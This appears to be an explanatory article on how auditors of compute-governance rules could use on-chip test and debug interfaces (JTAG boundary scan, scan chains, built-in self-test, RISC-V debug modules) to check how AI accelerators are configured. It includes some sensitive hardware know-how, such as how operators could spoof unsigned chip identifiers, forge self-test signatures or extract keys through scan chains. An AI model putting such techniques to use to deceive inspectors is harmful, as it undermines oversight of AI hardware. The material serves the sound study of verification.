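# Using on-chip test and debug interfaces to verify how AI accelerators are configured

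## What an auditor would want to know about an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, and the largest sites hold more than a hundred thousand of them. Like almost every complex chip, an accelerator contains test and debug logic, which is circuitry that lets engineers read, and often change, the chip's internal state from outside. Manufacturers include it to find faults in their chips and designs. The same circuitry might let an auditor (such as a regulator, a treaty body, or an inspector working for either) check a data centre operator's claims about its chips. Whether that would be worth doing depends on which facts the auditor needs and how hard the operator would try to hide the truth.

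### Compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing power it uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for this approach. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a building and a great deal of electricity, a government can stop someone from buying chips, and operations can be counted. Training data and algorithms lack these advantages because anyone can copy them for almost nothing. Chip supply is also concentrated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia dominates design and TSMC dominates manufacture. It also cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at those chips would affect few others.

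Some laws already work this way. The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari sees these regimes' reliance on self-reported figures as their weak point. The EU, the US and the UK have not set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

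Compute is a rough proxy for danger, and it is becoming less accurate. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it initially, and Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Perfect verification of a chip would therefore still leave a regulator with a good deal to find out, but a rule about chips that nobody can check would be worse.

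### The parts of an accelerator

The compute die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. On the H100 it has 80 billion transistors, most of them in arithmetic units and the small, fast memories that supply those units with data. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die in the same package and hold most of a model's weights while the chip works. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can generally run the model. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, but a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so operators often split a large model across several accelerators, each holding only part of it.

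The die also contains a few small management processors. They start the chip, load and check its firmware (the low-level software that makes the hardware usable), set power and clock speed, and manage cryptographic keys. They don't do any of the model's arithmetic, but they matter a lot to an auditor because much of what the chip can report about itself passes through them.

An accelerator connects to the server's main processor through PCI Express (PCIe) and to other accelerators through a faster link, called NVLink on Nvidia's chips. Frontier training depends on these faster links, which is why O'Gara and colleagues treat a cluster's wiring as something worth verifying in its own right. No single device can detect all of the wiring. A server's main processor can detect the PCIe links and network cards in that server, and a network switch can detect what is plugged into it. Verifying a claim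 about a whole cluster therefore requires combining readings from many devices.

Finally, the server has a management controller, a small separate computer on the circuit board that keeps running when the main processors are off. Technicians use it to read temperatures, restart machines and update firmware, and in many servers it has a slow side connection to the accelerators. The operator controls this computer and may be able to replace its software. An auditor who gets a reading through it therefore has to trust the operator, unless the accelerator itself signed the reading.

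### Configuration and workload state

An accelerator holds two kinds of information, configuration and workload state. Configuration determines what the chip is and what it may do. It consists of the chip's identity, fuse settings, firmware versions, enabled links and features, security mode and debug state. (A fuse here is a bit that the manufacturer can write once and nobody can reset.) Workload state is what the chip is processing, including model weights, training data and activations (the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an answer).

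An operator has much more reason to guard weights than configuration. Configuration takes up little space, changes rarely, and is largely the same on thousands of chips of one model. Disclosing it carries little risk, although an attacker who sees an old firmware version learns which known flaws to try. Weights run to gigabytes, and a frontier developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars producing them. No such developer will let an auditor take a copy, and a government worried about theft might not want the auditor to have one either. Test and debug logic doesn't distinguish between configuration and weights, because its designers built it to expose whatever a register or memory holds.

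The table below sorts eight facts that an auditor might ask for.

| Fact | A claim it would help to check | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | This is one of the chips the operator declared | Configuration |
| Performance limits set by fuses | The chip has only the cores and link speeds that its licence allows | Configuration |
| Firmware version | The chip runs an approved release, without known flaws | Configuration |
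| Enabled links | The chip can exchange data at high speed only with its declared neighbours | Configuration |
| Security mode | The chip's protections against outside reading are on | Configuration |
| Debug state | Nobody can halt the chip or rewrite its registers through the debug logic | Configuration |
| Operation counts | A training run stayed below a legal threshold | Workload state, in summary form |
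| Model identity | The weights in memory belong to the declared model | Workload state |

The operation-count row is hard to classify as configuration or workload. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. A counter is a register that looks the same as one holding a setting, but its value comes from the workload. Its readings don't reveal weights, but a series of them would show a competitor how hard the operator is training and when. Ansari adds that firmware can access these counters and that Nvidia meant them for debugging, so they are poor evidence against an operator who wants to falsify them. Links also belong to both categories, because which links are enabled is configuration and the traffic that crosses them is workload.

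Most of what the law covers is in the last two rows. A threshold of 10^25 operations applies to a workload, and a correctly configured accelerator can perform a forbidden training run as readily as a permitted one. Configuration still matters because the workload evidence depends on it. An operation count is only as reliable as the firmware that reports it, and that firmware can be relied on only if the debug logic that could alter it while it runs is securely locked.

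### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Chips already have a standard way of reporting their configuration to a distant party, and it uses a few ideas from cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An auditor who has the hash of the approved firmware can therefore recognise that firmware without reading it.

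A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. The check cannot show whether someone else has a copy of the private key.

The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret identity key and checks firmware before letting it run. According to Ansari, the H100's root of trust starts from keys that Nvidia fuses onto the GPU at manufacture, and the chip verifies the signature on its firmware as it boots. If the root of trust fails, an auditor has little reason to trust anything the chip reports afterwards.

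Attestation combines the three. The chip hashes its firmware and settings or records their values, then signs these measurements with a key rooted in its identity. The auditor checks the signature and compares each measurement with the published correct value, called the reference value. Schellekens (2012), in a doctoral thesis on trusted computing, describes the aim as letting a platform report its integrity to external parties in a form they can verify. Google already verifies remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

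Google, however, is checking its own machines, while a treaty inspector would be checking chips held by another party, who could take them apart. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are areas of a processor that shield code and data from the rest of the machine and use attestation to prove it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that current TEEs rely on the manufacturer being honest and on people with physical access not attacking the chip. An auditor may be unable to assume either.

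### How hard the operator would try to cheat

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how the adversary behaves. The report uses "adversary" in the computer-security sense, to mean anyone trying to get round a mechanism, which could be an ordinary company dodging a rule.

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be found out.
- In a covertly adversarial one they will spend substantial resources, but they still want to avoid being caught.
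- In an openly adversarial one they will spend very heavily and are indifferent to discovery.

The scale measures an adversary's attitude as well as its money, and either can change without the other. A rich state that wants to stay in a treaty while cheating on it is a covert adversary. If it leaves the treaty, it becomes an open adversary with the same laboratories and chips.

This affects how much physical protection a chip needs. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skills and budget to defeat it, and tamper-evident if it doesn't prevent attacks but lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that one has happened. Tamper-evidence is a much less demanding standard, but it may be enough against the first two kinds of adversary, since both fear discovery. CNAS reaches the same view where occasional physical inspections are possible, and sees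 full tamper-proofing as a later step that would make inspections less necessary. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, concedes that unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but argues that most such attacks would leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. Under this proposal, the inspector would first check that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, then look for tampering with the mechanism that authenticates firmware. The inspector could also read the chip through its test logic during such a visit, since this requires someone to attach equipment to the machine.

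Inspectors cannot look at every chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that they name a random sample by unique identifier and have the operator produce those chips. Such a sample is likely to include an altered chip if cheating is widespread. If a fraction f of the chips at a large site has been altered, the probability that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. For example, if an operator has altered 1,000 chips out of 100,000, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of catching the operator falls to 78%, which is probably still high enough to worry an operator who fears being caught.

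Sampling works poorly when a few altered chips are enough to break a rule. If ten chips in 100,000 are altered, the same sample finds one about 3% of the time. O'Gara and colleagues describe such a case, in which a rule limits the size of clusters but a small number of compromised devices could pass training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

Against an open adversary, evidence of tampering may only confirm what the other parties already know, and the altered chips keep working. The hardware therefore has to resist the attack or respond to it, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the enclosure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the existing work concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts,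 so any sealed enclosure around it has to let the heat out.

Ansari nevertheless argues for tamper evidence as the standard even where the adversary is a state, comparing it to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which aim to detect violations and cannot make them impossible. Even a state would struggle to open and edit the circuits of thousands of accelerators, because the work is slow and expensive and must be done one chip at a time. The standard seems right for a state that still cares about being caught, but it does little about one that no longer cares. It also misses what Ansari regards as the more serious threat from states, a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging. Such a backdoor would spread through an entire production run and leave no evidence of tampering, because nobody would have altered the chips after they left the factory.

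## The test port and boundary scan

An inspector who wanted to read a chip directly would normally start at its test port, a connection of four or five wires that follows the IEEE 1149.1 standard. Engineers usually call it JTAG, after the Joint Test Action Group that designed it. ASSET InterTech, which sells tools for the port, says most devices of any complexity have one. The port was first used to find bad solder joints on circuit boards. A factory testing its own boards has no reason to expect deception, and the standard's designers gave the port no defence against a dishonest owner.

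### Why engineers invented boundary scan

Manufacturers used to check an assembled board by pressing it onto a bed of nails, a fixture with spring-loaded pins that touch chosen points in the board's wiring. This became difficult with surface mounting, which solders chips to small pads on the board's surface instead of passing their legs through holes. IEEE (2001) gives the difficulty of making reliable contact with such small features as a reason for the standard. In many modern packages, the solder joints are beneath the chip, where probes cannot reach them.

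Boundary scan replaces external probes with small storage cells inside the chip, one between each pin and the internal logic. In normal use, each cell lets the signal through. In test mode, it can record the value at the pin or set the pin to a value the tester chooses. The cells form a shift register, a row of one-bit stores in which each clock pulse moves every bit one place along, so a tester can load or read thousands of pins through two data wires.

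The group behind the design formed in Europe in 1985 and added North American members the following year. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers that publishes technical standards, adopted the group's proposal and approved the first edition in February 1990. A 2001 revision mostly tidied the text. IEEE (2013) added much more, but all the additions are optional, and nearly every chip that complied with the old edition still complies. The most important addition for an auditor is an identifier for individual chips. The 2013 edition has been formally inactive since March 2024 because IEEE moves standards off its active list if they go ten years without revision. The project to revise IEEE's *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture* began in 2022 and is still open.

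### The wires and the controller

Each wire of the port has one job.

- The test clock (TCK) sets the pace. It runs independently of the chip's own clocks, so a tester can move data through the test logic while the chip carries on working.
- Test mode select (TMS) steers the port's controller, which reads this wire each time the clock rises.
- Test data in (TDI) brings instructions and data into the chip, one bit at a time.
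- Test data out (TDO) takes bits out of the chip, changing each time the clock falls.
- Test reset (TRST), which is optional, returns the controller to its starting state at once, without waiting for the clock.

The controller is a circuit with 16 states. On each rising clock edge, it moves to another state or stays where it is, depending only on whether TMS is 0 or 1. It can wait in Test-Logic-Reset or Run-Test/Idle between operations. The other 14 states form two matching loops of seven, one for moving data (with DR in the state names) and one for moving instructions (with IR). The table lists the two waiting states and the data loop.

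| State | What happens there | Next state if TMS is 0 | Next state if TMS is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Logic-Reset | Test logic is off and the chip works normally | Run-Test/Idle | Stays |
| Run-Test/Idle | Waits, or runs a self-test if the instruction calls for one | Stays | Select-DR-Scan |
| Select-DR-Scan | Nothing; the route divides here | Capture-DR | Select-IR-Scan |
| Capture-DR | The register copies in values from the chip | Shift-DR | Exit1-DR |
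| Shift-DR | The register moves one bit towards the output at each clock | Stays | Exit1-DR |
| Exit1-DR | Nothing; the route divides here | Pause-DR | Update-DR |
| Pause-DR | Shifting waits | Stays | Exit2-DR |
| Exit2-DR | Nothing; the route divides here | Shift-DR | Update-DR |
| Update-DR | The values that the tester shifted in take effect | Run-Test/Idle | Select-DR-Scan |

The instruction loop has the same layout, except that a 1 in Select-IR-Scan leads back to Test-Logic-Reset. Five 1s in a row return the controller to Test-Logic-Reset from any of its 16 states, so a tester can always start from a known state.

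### Instructions and the registers they select

A chip with a test port has one instruction register and several data registers. The code in the instruction register determines which data register connects the data-in and data-out wires when the controller goes through the data loop. A new code takes effect only in Update-IR, after all its bits have arrived, so a half-loaded instruction does nothing. Google's Coral NPU, a processor core for AI, has such an instruction register. According to *Debugging on Coral NPU*, the debug standard the core follows requires this register to be at least five bits wide and to reset to 00001, the code for IDCODE.

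| Instruction | Data register | Effect | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYPASS | Bypass (1 bit) | Passes data straight through; the chip works normally | Yes |
| IDCODE | Identification (32 bits) | Outputs a code for the chip's type; the chip works normally | No |
| SAMPLE | Boundary cells | Records the signals at the pins; the chip works normally | Yes |
| PRELOAD | Boundary cells | Loads values ready for a later test; the chip works normally | Yes |
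| EXTEST | Boundary cells | Drives the output pins from the cells and records the input pins | Yes |
| ECIDCODE | Electronic chip identification | Outputs an identifier for the individual chip | No (new in 2013) |

A tester uses PRELOAD before EXTEST because EXTEST takes over the output pins as soon as it becomes active. If the boundary-scan cells didn't already hold known values, the chip would briefly send arbitrary signals to the components connected to it.

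For an operator, the main difference between these instructions is whether the machine has to stop. An auditor could read an accelerator's IDCODE without interrupting a training run. SAMPLE doesn't interrupt the chip either, but it records the bits crossing the pins, which may include fragments of workload state. EXTEST disconnects the pins from the chip's internal logic, and IEEE warns that this logic may afterwards be in an indeterminate state until someone resets it. The operator would have to save the job, stop it, and restart the chip after the test.

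Manufacturers can add private instructions for their own use without documenting how those instructions work. They must, however, identify any instruction codes that could make the chip operate hazardously, for instance by turning an input into an output that conflicts with the signal from a neighbouring chip. An auditor should therefore not try undocumented codes.

### Reading an identity code

Reading an IDCODE takes five steps from an unknown starting state.

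1. Hold TMS at 1 for five clock cycles. The controller reaches Test-Logic-Reset, which selects IDCODE automatically on any chip that has an identification register.
2. Set TMS to 0, 1 and 0 on the next three cycles. The controller passes through Run-Test/Idle and Select-DR-Scan to Capture-DR.
3. Keep TMS at 0 for one cycle. The identification register loads its code and the controller enters Shift-DR.
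4. Keep TMS at 0 for 31 more cycles, then set it to 1 for one cycle. The tester reads one bit in each of these 32 cycles, starting with the lowest, and the last cycle takes the controller to Exit1-DR.
5. Set TMS to 1 and then 0. The controller goes through Update-DR and back to Run-Test/Idle.

The procedure takes 43 clock cycles, or 4.3 microseconds with a 10 MHz test clock. The tester doesn't have to load an instruction, so it doesn't need to know the length of the chip's instruction register or any of its instruction codes. IEEE calls this blind interrogation and intended it for boards whose components may vary.

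Suppose that the 32 bits, written with the highest first, come to 2A5C1357 in hexadecimal. (This value is invented.) They divide into four fields.

| Bits | Field | Value in binary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31–28 | Version | 0010 | Version 2 of the part |
| 27–12 | Part number | 1010010111000001 | Part A5C1 in the manufacturer's own numbering |
| 11–1 | Manufacturer | 00110101011 | Entry 43 in the fourth section of the industry's list |
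| 0 | Fixed bit | 1 | An identification register is present |

The manufacturer field holds a code from a list maintained by JEDEC, an electronics standards body. The field's first four bits give the number of sections of the list to skip, here three, and its last seven (0101011, or 43) give the entry in the next section. Interpreting the part number requires the manufacturer's documents.

The fixed bit is there because the identification register is optional. On a chip without one, reset selects the bypass register, which always loads a 0. The first bit out therefore shows the tester whether 31 more identification bits follow.

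### Several chips on one chain

Most boards have several chips with test ports, and separate wires for each would take up space. Instead, the clock and mode wires usually connect to every chip in parallel, so all the controllers change state together, and each chip's data output connects to the next chip's data input.

A tester can list the chips on such a chain without knowing how many there are. After a reset, it goes to Shift-DR and reads the first bit. If that bit is 1, the next 31 complete the identity code of the chip nearest the output. If it is 0, that chip has no identification register and the next bit belongs to the next chip. Meanwhile, the tester feeds a dummy code into the far end of the chain. This code contains a manufacturer number (00001111111) that no compliant chip may use, so when it emerges, the tester has read every chip. A chain of eight accelerators with identification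 registers would produce 256 bits before the dummy code, or 225 if one of them had no such register.

To work on one chip, the tester loads an instruction for that chip and BYPASS for the rest. In IEEE's example, the tester works on chip 57 on a board of 100, and each of the other 99 chips adds a single bit to the path. The code for BYPASS is all 1s, and an unconnected data input also reads as 1. If the data wire breaks, the chips beyond the break therefore go into BYPASS when the tester next loads instructions, and BYPASS doesn't disturb their normal work.

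This list covers only the chips on the chain. A board designer can divide a board into several chains or leave a chip off all of them, and an operator adding an undeclared chip would have no reason to connect it to a chain. An auditor would still have to compare the list with the board.

### Finding which pins are wired together

Boundary scan was created to test connections. The test sends known values out of some pins and records what arrives at others. A simple method gives each connection its own binary number, excluding all 0s and all 1s. The tester drives the first digit of every number at once, records the inputs, then repeats this for each remaining digit. The digits recorded at each input pin form the number of the output that feeds it. Ten digits are enough for 1,000 connections. If an input pin receives only 0s or only 1s, its wire is probably broken or short-circuited. Matching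 numbers at two inputs that should differ suggest that their wires touch.

The test itself is fast. If eight chips on a chain have 2,000 boundary cells each, shifting in one pattern with a 10 MHz clock takes 1.6 milliseconds, and the results of that pattern come out while the next goes in. Opening the server, attaching the equipment and restarting the chips afterwards would take far longer.

An auditor would also need a Boundary-Scan Description Language (BSDL) file for each chip, which lists the instruction codes and shows which cell belongs to which pin. IEEE has required manufacturers to document compliant chips in this language since 2001. The auditor would also need a document showing the board's intended wiring, which would serve as the reference value does in attestation. Both documents come from companies that the auditor may have to trust, although the auditor could check them against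 a few boards bought independently.

If the documents are available and the readings are genuine, boundary scan can identify the type of chip at each position on an accelerator board's chain and show which pins of those chips are wired to one another. The wiring information could help verify a rule about which accelerators may exchange data at high speed. If the test shows that no wire joins two chips directly, no firmware change can create a direct link between them. Finding a wire is weaker evidence because firmware or a fuse may have turned the link off. The test can also miss a wire that leads to a chip outside the chain, since an input fed by such a chip may look much like an unconnected one.

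Boundary cells sit at the pins, so they don't show the chip's internal registers, firmware or memory contents. Two accelerators of the same type with different firmware, fuse settings and security modes would give the same wiring results. Of the eight facts that an auditor might ask for, boundary scan is therefore relevant to only chip identity and enabled links, and it can't settle either. The same port can also give access to the inside of the chip. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (Pearce, Karri and Tan, 2023) describes chains of internal registers that designers typically connect to it. On the Coral NPU, the port leads to a debug module that can halt the processor and read its memory.

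### High-speed links between accelerators

Ordinary boundary scan works least well on the links that matter most for frontier training. Keysight's *New IEEE Standards for Board and System Tests* explains that IEEE 1149.1 was written mainly for connections in which one wire carries a steady voltage. Fast links usually use a pair of wires carrying opposite signals, and the receiver measures the difference between them. Many also have a capacitor in each wire, which blocks a steady voltage and passes only changes. EXTEST puts a steady voltage on the pin, so the cell at the other end may record nothing useful. A break in one wire of a pair can also go unnoticed because the other wire still produces a difference.

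The IEEE published an extension, 1149.6, in 2003 to deal with both problems. It adds receivers that detect changes in voltage and instructions that send pulses. AMD's *TAP Controller Instruction Availability* (2026) lists these instructions for Versal chips, some of which include processors for AI, as EXTEST_PULSE (a single pulse) and EXTEST_TRAIN (a series of pulses). The latest edition of the extension, IEEE's *Standard for Boundary-Scan Testing of Advanced Digital Networks* (2016), became inactive in March 2026 under the same ten-year rule as the standard it extends. A revision has been under way since 2024.

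If two accelerators on one board both support the extension, an auditor could confirm that a given pair of pins on one connects to a given pair on the other. The result would not show how fast the link runs, whether it is switched on, or whether it has ever carried data. The test pulses are far slower than the link's normal traffic, so a connection that passes the test may still fail at full speed.

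Links that leave the board are harder to check. The far end of a cable belongs to a different chain, so the inspector would have to run tests on two machines together. If the cable leads to a switch, the test can show only that the accelerator is wired to the switch. The switch's settings determine which accelerators can exchange data, and its boundary cells don't show those settings. Optical links add electronics at each end that probably won't pass slow test pulses. Boundary scan could therefore help check the wiring inside a server, but it couldn't show how large a cluster is, which an inspector would need to know to verify a limit on cluster size.

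Some chips may not allow the test. On the Versal, setting one fuse permanently disables every test-port instruction except IDCODE. An operator might have good security reasons for setting it. An auditor could then still read the type of chip but couldn't test its connections.

### Telling one chip from another

An IDCODE identifies a type of chip. Every accelerator of the same part and version returns the same 32 bits, so the code can't show that a particular chip is one the operator declared. It may not distinguish between two products either. An export version of an accelerator can be the same silicon with some features fused off, and it has its own part number only if the manufacturer treats it as a separate type. IEEE chose a 16-bit part number so that a wrong component would be unlikely to return the expected code. This protects against random assembly mistakes but not against deliberate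 substitution.

The electronic chip identifier, which a tester reads with the 2013 edition's ECIDCODE instruction, is meant to distinguish individual chips. Keysight compares it to a serial number. IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of the IEEE's American arm, reports that the identifier can record where the chip was made, which silicon wafer it came from and its position on that wafer. Manufacturers can add the chip's speed and temperature ratings from testing. An auditor with a list of identifiers from the factory could check whether a particular accelerator was on it and notice if the same identifier appeared in two data centres.

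C.J. Clark, who chaired the working group for the 2013 edition, told the publication that storing this information in one-time-programmable memory would virtually eliminate counterfeiting by re-marking, in which a seller prints a better grade on a cheap chip's package. He said a buyer could read the identifier with tools costing less than $250. Clark ran a company that sold test technology, but his claim about re-marking is plausible because the seller changes only the printing on the package. He expected most digital chips to have identifiers with such grades within about five years of the standard gaining a foothold. The feature remains optional, so an auditor would have to check whether a given accelerator has it.

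An operator trying to deceive an inspector has more options than a seller with a printing machine. None of the readings that IEEE 1149.1 defines are signed, including the IDCODE and the electronic chip identifier, so anyone who has read a genuine identifier once can build a device that returns the same bits. Unlike a signed attestation, a test-port reading doesn't prove which chip produced it. The auditor has to establish that by inspecting the hardware and tracing the wires from the connector to the chip.

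## Scan chains, self-test and debug modules inside the chip

Boundary scan covers only the pins, but the test port usually connects to circuits inside the chip as well. These can include scan chains, which expose the one-bit storage elements spread through the chip's logic; self-test circuits, which let the chip check itself; and debug modules, which control its processors. Together, they could give access to most of the configuration an auditor might ask about, and to much of the workload state an operator wants to hide.

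### Scan chains

A digital chip holds its working state in flip-flops, one-bit stores that take a new value at each tick of the chip's clock. The logic between the flip-flops calculates the new values from the old ones. Pearce and colleagues explain that designers turn flip-flops into a scan chain by giving each one a multiplexer, a switch that selects an input. Each flip-flop then takes its value from the logic in normal mode and from its neighbour in test mode, which makes the whole row a shift register during testing.

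A factory test repeats three steps.

1. Shift: the tester puts the chip in test mode and moves a chosen pattern into the chain, one bit per clock cycle.
2. Capture: the chip returns to normal mode for one cycle, and the flip-flops record what the logic makes of the pattern.
3. Shift out: the chip goes back to test mode and the recorded bits leave the chain while the next pattern enters.

Suppose two flip-flops feed an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and a third flip-flop records the result. The tester loads a 1 into each of the first two and should then read a 1 from the third. If it reads a 0, the gate or its wiring is faulty.

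To find out what the chip was doing, an engineer stops the clock during normal work, switches to test mode and shifts out whatever the flip-flops hold. This reaches nearly all the flip-flops in the logic, including those holding settings and those holding numbers passing through the arithmetic units. It doesn't directly reach the larger on-chip memories or the HBM, which store bits in other kinds of cell. Shifting also overwrites the state, so the chip can resume its work only if the engineer puts every bit back.

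The main difficulty for an auditor is that a scan chain has no addresses. To read one bit, the tester has to shift out every bit between it and the output, and some of those may belong to the workload. Researchers have recovered secret keys from data shifted out this way. The auditor would also need the manufacturer's map of the chain to know which bit records, say, the security mode.

### Compressing the patterns and responses

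A large chip has too many flip-flops for one chain. With 10 million of them and a 10 MHz test clock, each pattern would take a second to shift in, and 10,000 patterns would take nearly three hours. If the designer splits the flip-flops into 1,000 chains that shift in parallel, the same test takes ten seconds, but the chip doesn't have 2,000 spare pins for the chains' inputs and outputs.

Designers therefore add compression at both ends. At the input, a small circuit expands a few bits into values for all the chains. This works because most tests depend on only a few of the flip-flops, and the others can hold any value. At the output, another circuit combines bits from the chains using exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. If ten outputs serve 1,000 chains, each output bit might be the XOR of 100 captured bits. A single wrong bit changes the result, but two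 wrong bits in the same group cancel out. Mulhem, Ewert and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip*, note that designers can make such cancellation rarer only by using more chip area.

Compression makes the raw bits harder to read, but it is not a privacy measure. Designs commonly include a mode that bypasses it, because engineers need the individual bits to diagnose a failed chip.

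### Reaching one block or one instrument

IEEE 1500, first published in 2005, is one of two IEEE standards that let a tester work on part of a chip. It specifies a wrapper around a large block of the design, such as a processor core. The wrapper has an instruction register, a bypass, and cells at the block's inputs and outputs, so it does for a block roughly what boundary scan does for a whole chip. HBM stacks also have a test port based on this standard, which manufacturers use to test and repair the memory after mounting it beside the accelerator die.

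IEEE 1687, published in 2014, covers instruments, which are small circuits that measure or test something, such as temperature sensors and memory testers. Each instrument has a register, and a one-bit switch in the chain determines whether the path runs through that register or around it. If a chip has 1,000 instruments with 32-bit registers, a plain chain through all of them would be 32,000 bits long. With every switch set to skip its instrument, the path is 1,000 bits long, and adding one instrument's register makes it 1,032. The standard also defines a language in which manufacturers describe the network, so that software can work out which switches to set.

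A network of this kind suits an auditor better than a scan chain does, because a manufacturer could give the fuse settings, firmware version and debug state their own registers, and a tester could read those without shifting out anything else. However, the switches are designed to save time and don't prevent a tester from opening the path to a more sensitive instrument. The values read out also aren't digitally signed.

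### Built-in self-test

Built-in self-test puts the tester on the chip. It takes a start command, sometimes with a seed (a starting value), and returns a pass-or-fail result or a short code. A linear-feedback shift register generates the test patterns. Its next input is the XOR of some of the bits it already holds, which produces a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. The chip applies these patterns through its scan chains and feeds the responses into a second register, which compresses them into a code called a signature (unrelated to digital signatures). The tester compares this signature with that of a fault-free chip.

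Logic self-test can reach most of the flip-flops and gates in a block. A similar circuit tests a memory by writing known values to it and reading them back. Both tests overwrite the existing state, so two chips with different firmware would normally give the same signature. Passing therefore shows that the silicon works but little about how it is configured.

A signature register takes little computation, but it would fail as an auditor's fingerprint of data such as the bits of the configuration registers. A 4-bit version shows why. At each clock cycle, the register shifts its bits one place right and drops the last. The new first bit is the XOR of the incoming bit and the two rightmost bits before the shift. In this example, the register starts at 0000 and takes in the response 10110010.

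| Clock cycle | Incoming bit | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1010 |
| 4 | 1 | 0101 |
| 5 | 0 | 1010 |
| 6 | 0 | 1101 |
| 7 | 1 | 0110 |
| 8 | 0 | 1011 |

The signature is 1011. If a fault flips the third bit of the response, the signature becomes 1101 and the chip fails the test.

Each bit of the signature is the XOR of a fixed set of response bits. If r1 to r8 are the response bits and ⊕ means XOR, then:

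- first bit = r2 ⊕ r4 ⊕ r5 ⊕ r8
- second bit = r1 ⊕ r3 ⊕ r4 ⊕ r7
- third bit = r2 ⊕ r3 ⊕ r6
- fourth bit = r1 ⊕ r2 ⊕ r5

The signature is therefore a linear function of the response, meaning that the signature of the XOR of two responses is the XOR of their signatures. So the effect of an error on the signature depends only on which bits are wrong. For example, flipping bits 3, 6 and 7 together leaves the signature unchanged, whatever the response was.

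Random faults rarely produce such a combination. Mulhem and colleagues give the probability that a wrong response has the right signature as (2^(L−n) − 1) / (2^L − 1), where L is the number of bits in the response and n is the number of bits in the register. The formula treats all wrong responses as equally likely. In the example, the probability is 15 in 255, or about 6%. With a 32-bit register and a long response, it is about one in four billion, which is low enough for factory testing.

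The signature doesn't stop someone who can choose the bits. A cheat who wants the first four bits to be 0000 can solve the equations for the other four and get 00001100, which also has the signature 1011. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a signature register of any length n lets the cheat choose all but the last n bits freely and then calculate those n bits to match.

The signature doesn't hide the bits either. Mulhem and colleagues point out that if the response is no longer than the register, the signature reveals all of it. In the example, someone who reads the register after four cycles can calculate the first four bits, and a second reading after eight cycles gives the rest. A single signature of a long response reveals much less, but a tester who can repeat the test on the same data and stop it at different points can recover the data piece by piece.

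Mulhem and colleagues replace the signature register with a keyed hash, which combines the response with a secret key held in the chip. A remote tester sends a seed, the chip runs the test, and the tester compares the 256-bit result with a list prepared for that chip. The key matters most for short responses. One benchmark circuit produces only 14 bits, so without a key anyone could hash all 16,384 possible responses and find the match. In their prototype, the hash engine needed about 7% as much programmable logic as the small processor system they added it to.

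A keyed hash removes both weaknesses of the signature register against anyone who lacks the key and can only see the result. It doesn't help if the operator can feed chosen bits into the hash engine, because the engine will produce a valid result for those bits. An auditor would therefore also need assurance about the wiring between the configuration registers and the engine.

### Debug modules and the Coral NPU

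Engineers use a debug module to find mistakes in software and hardware while a processor runs. They send it commands, and it returns the contents of registers and memory. Google's Coral NPU is a useful example because both its design and a description of its debug port are public. Google's *Coral NPU datasheet* describes it as an open-source AI accelerator for wearable devices, with 8 kilobytes of memory for instructions and 32 kilobytes for data. According to CNX Software's *Google’s open-source, RISC-V-based Coral NPU is integrated into Synaptics SL2610 Edge AI* (2025), the base design draws only a few milliwatts. Its matrix unit was still under development when Antmicro's *Renode and Verilator for Coral NPU* (2026) appeared. The Coral NPU is much smaller than a data-centre accelerator, but the management processors on a large accelerator are also small cores that run firmware, and engineers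 need some way to debug them too.

Coral uses RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions with its own debug specification. A circuit called the debug transport module turns the bits arriving at the test port into reads and writes of the debug module's registers. RISC-V International's *Debug Transport Module (DTM) (non-ISA extension)* mentions that a chip could offer the same access over USB, so the debug module may still be reachable even if an inspector finds the test pins disconnected.

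Five EmbedDev's *Debug Module (DM)*, a copy of one version of the specification, sets out how a debugger reads a processor register.

1. The debugger writes a halt request. The core has to stop within a second and typically needs only a few clock cycles.
2. The debugger writes a command that names the register.
3. It waits for a busy flag to clear and checks an error field.
4. It reads the value from the module's data register.
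5. It writes a resume request and the core carries on.

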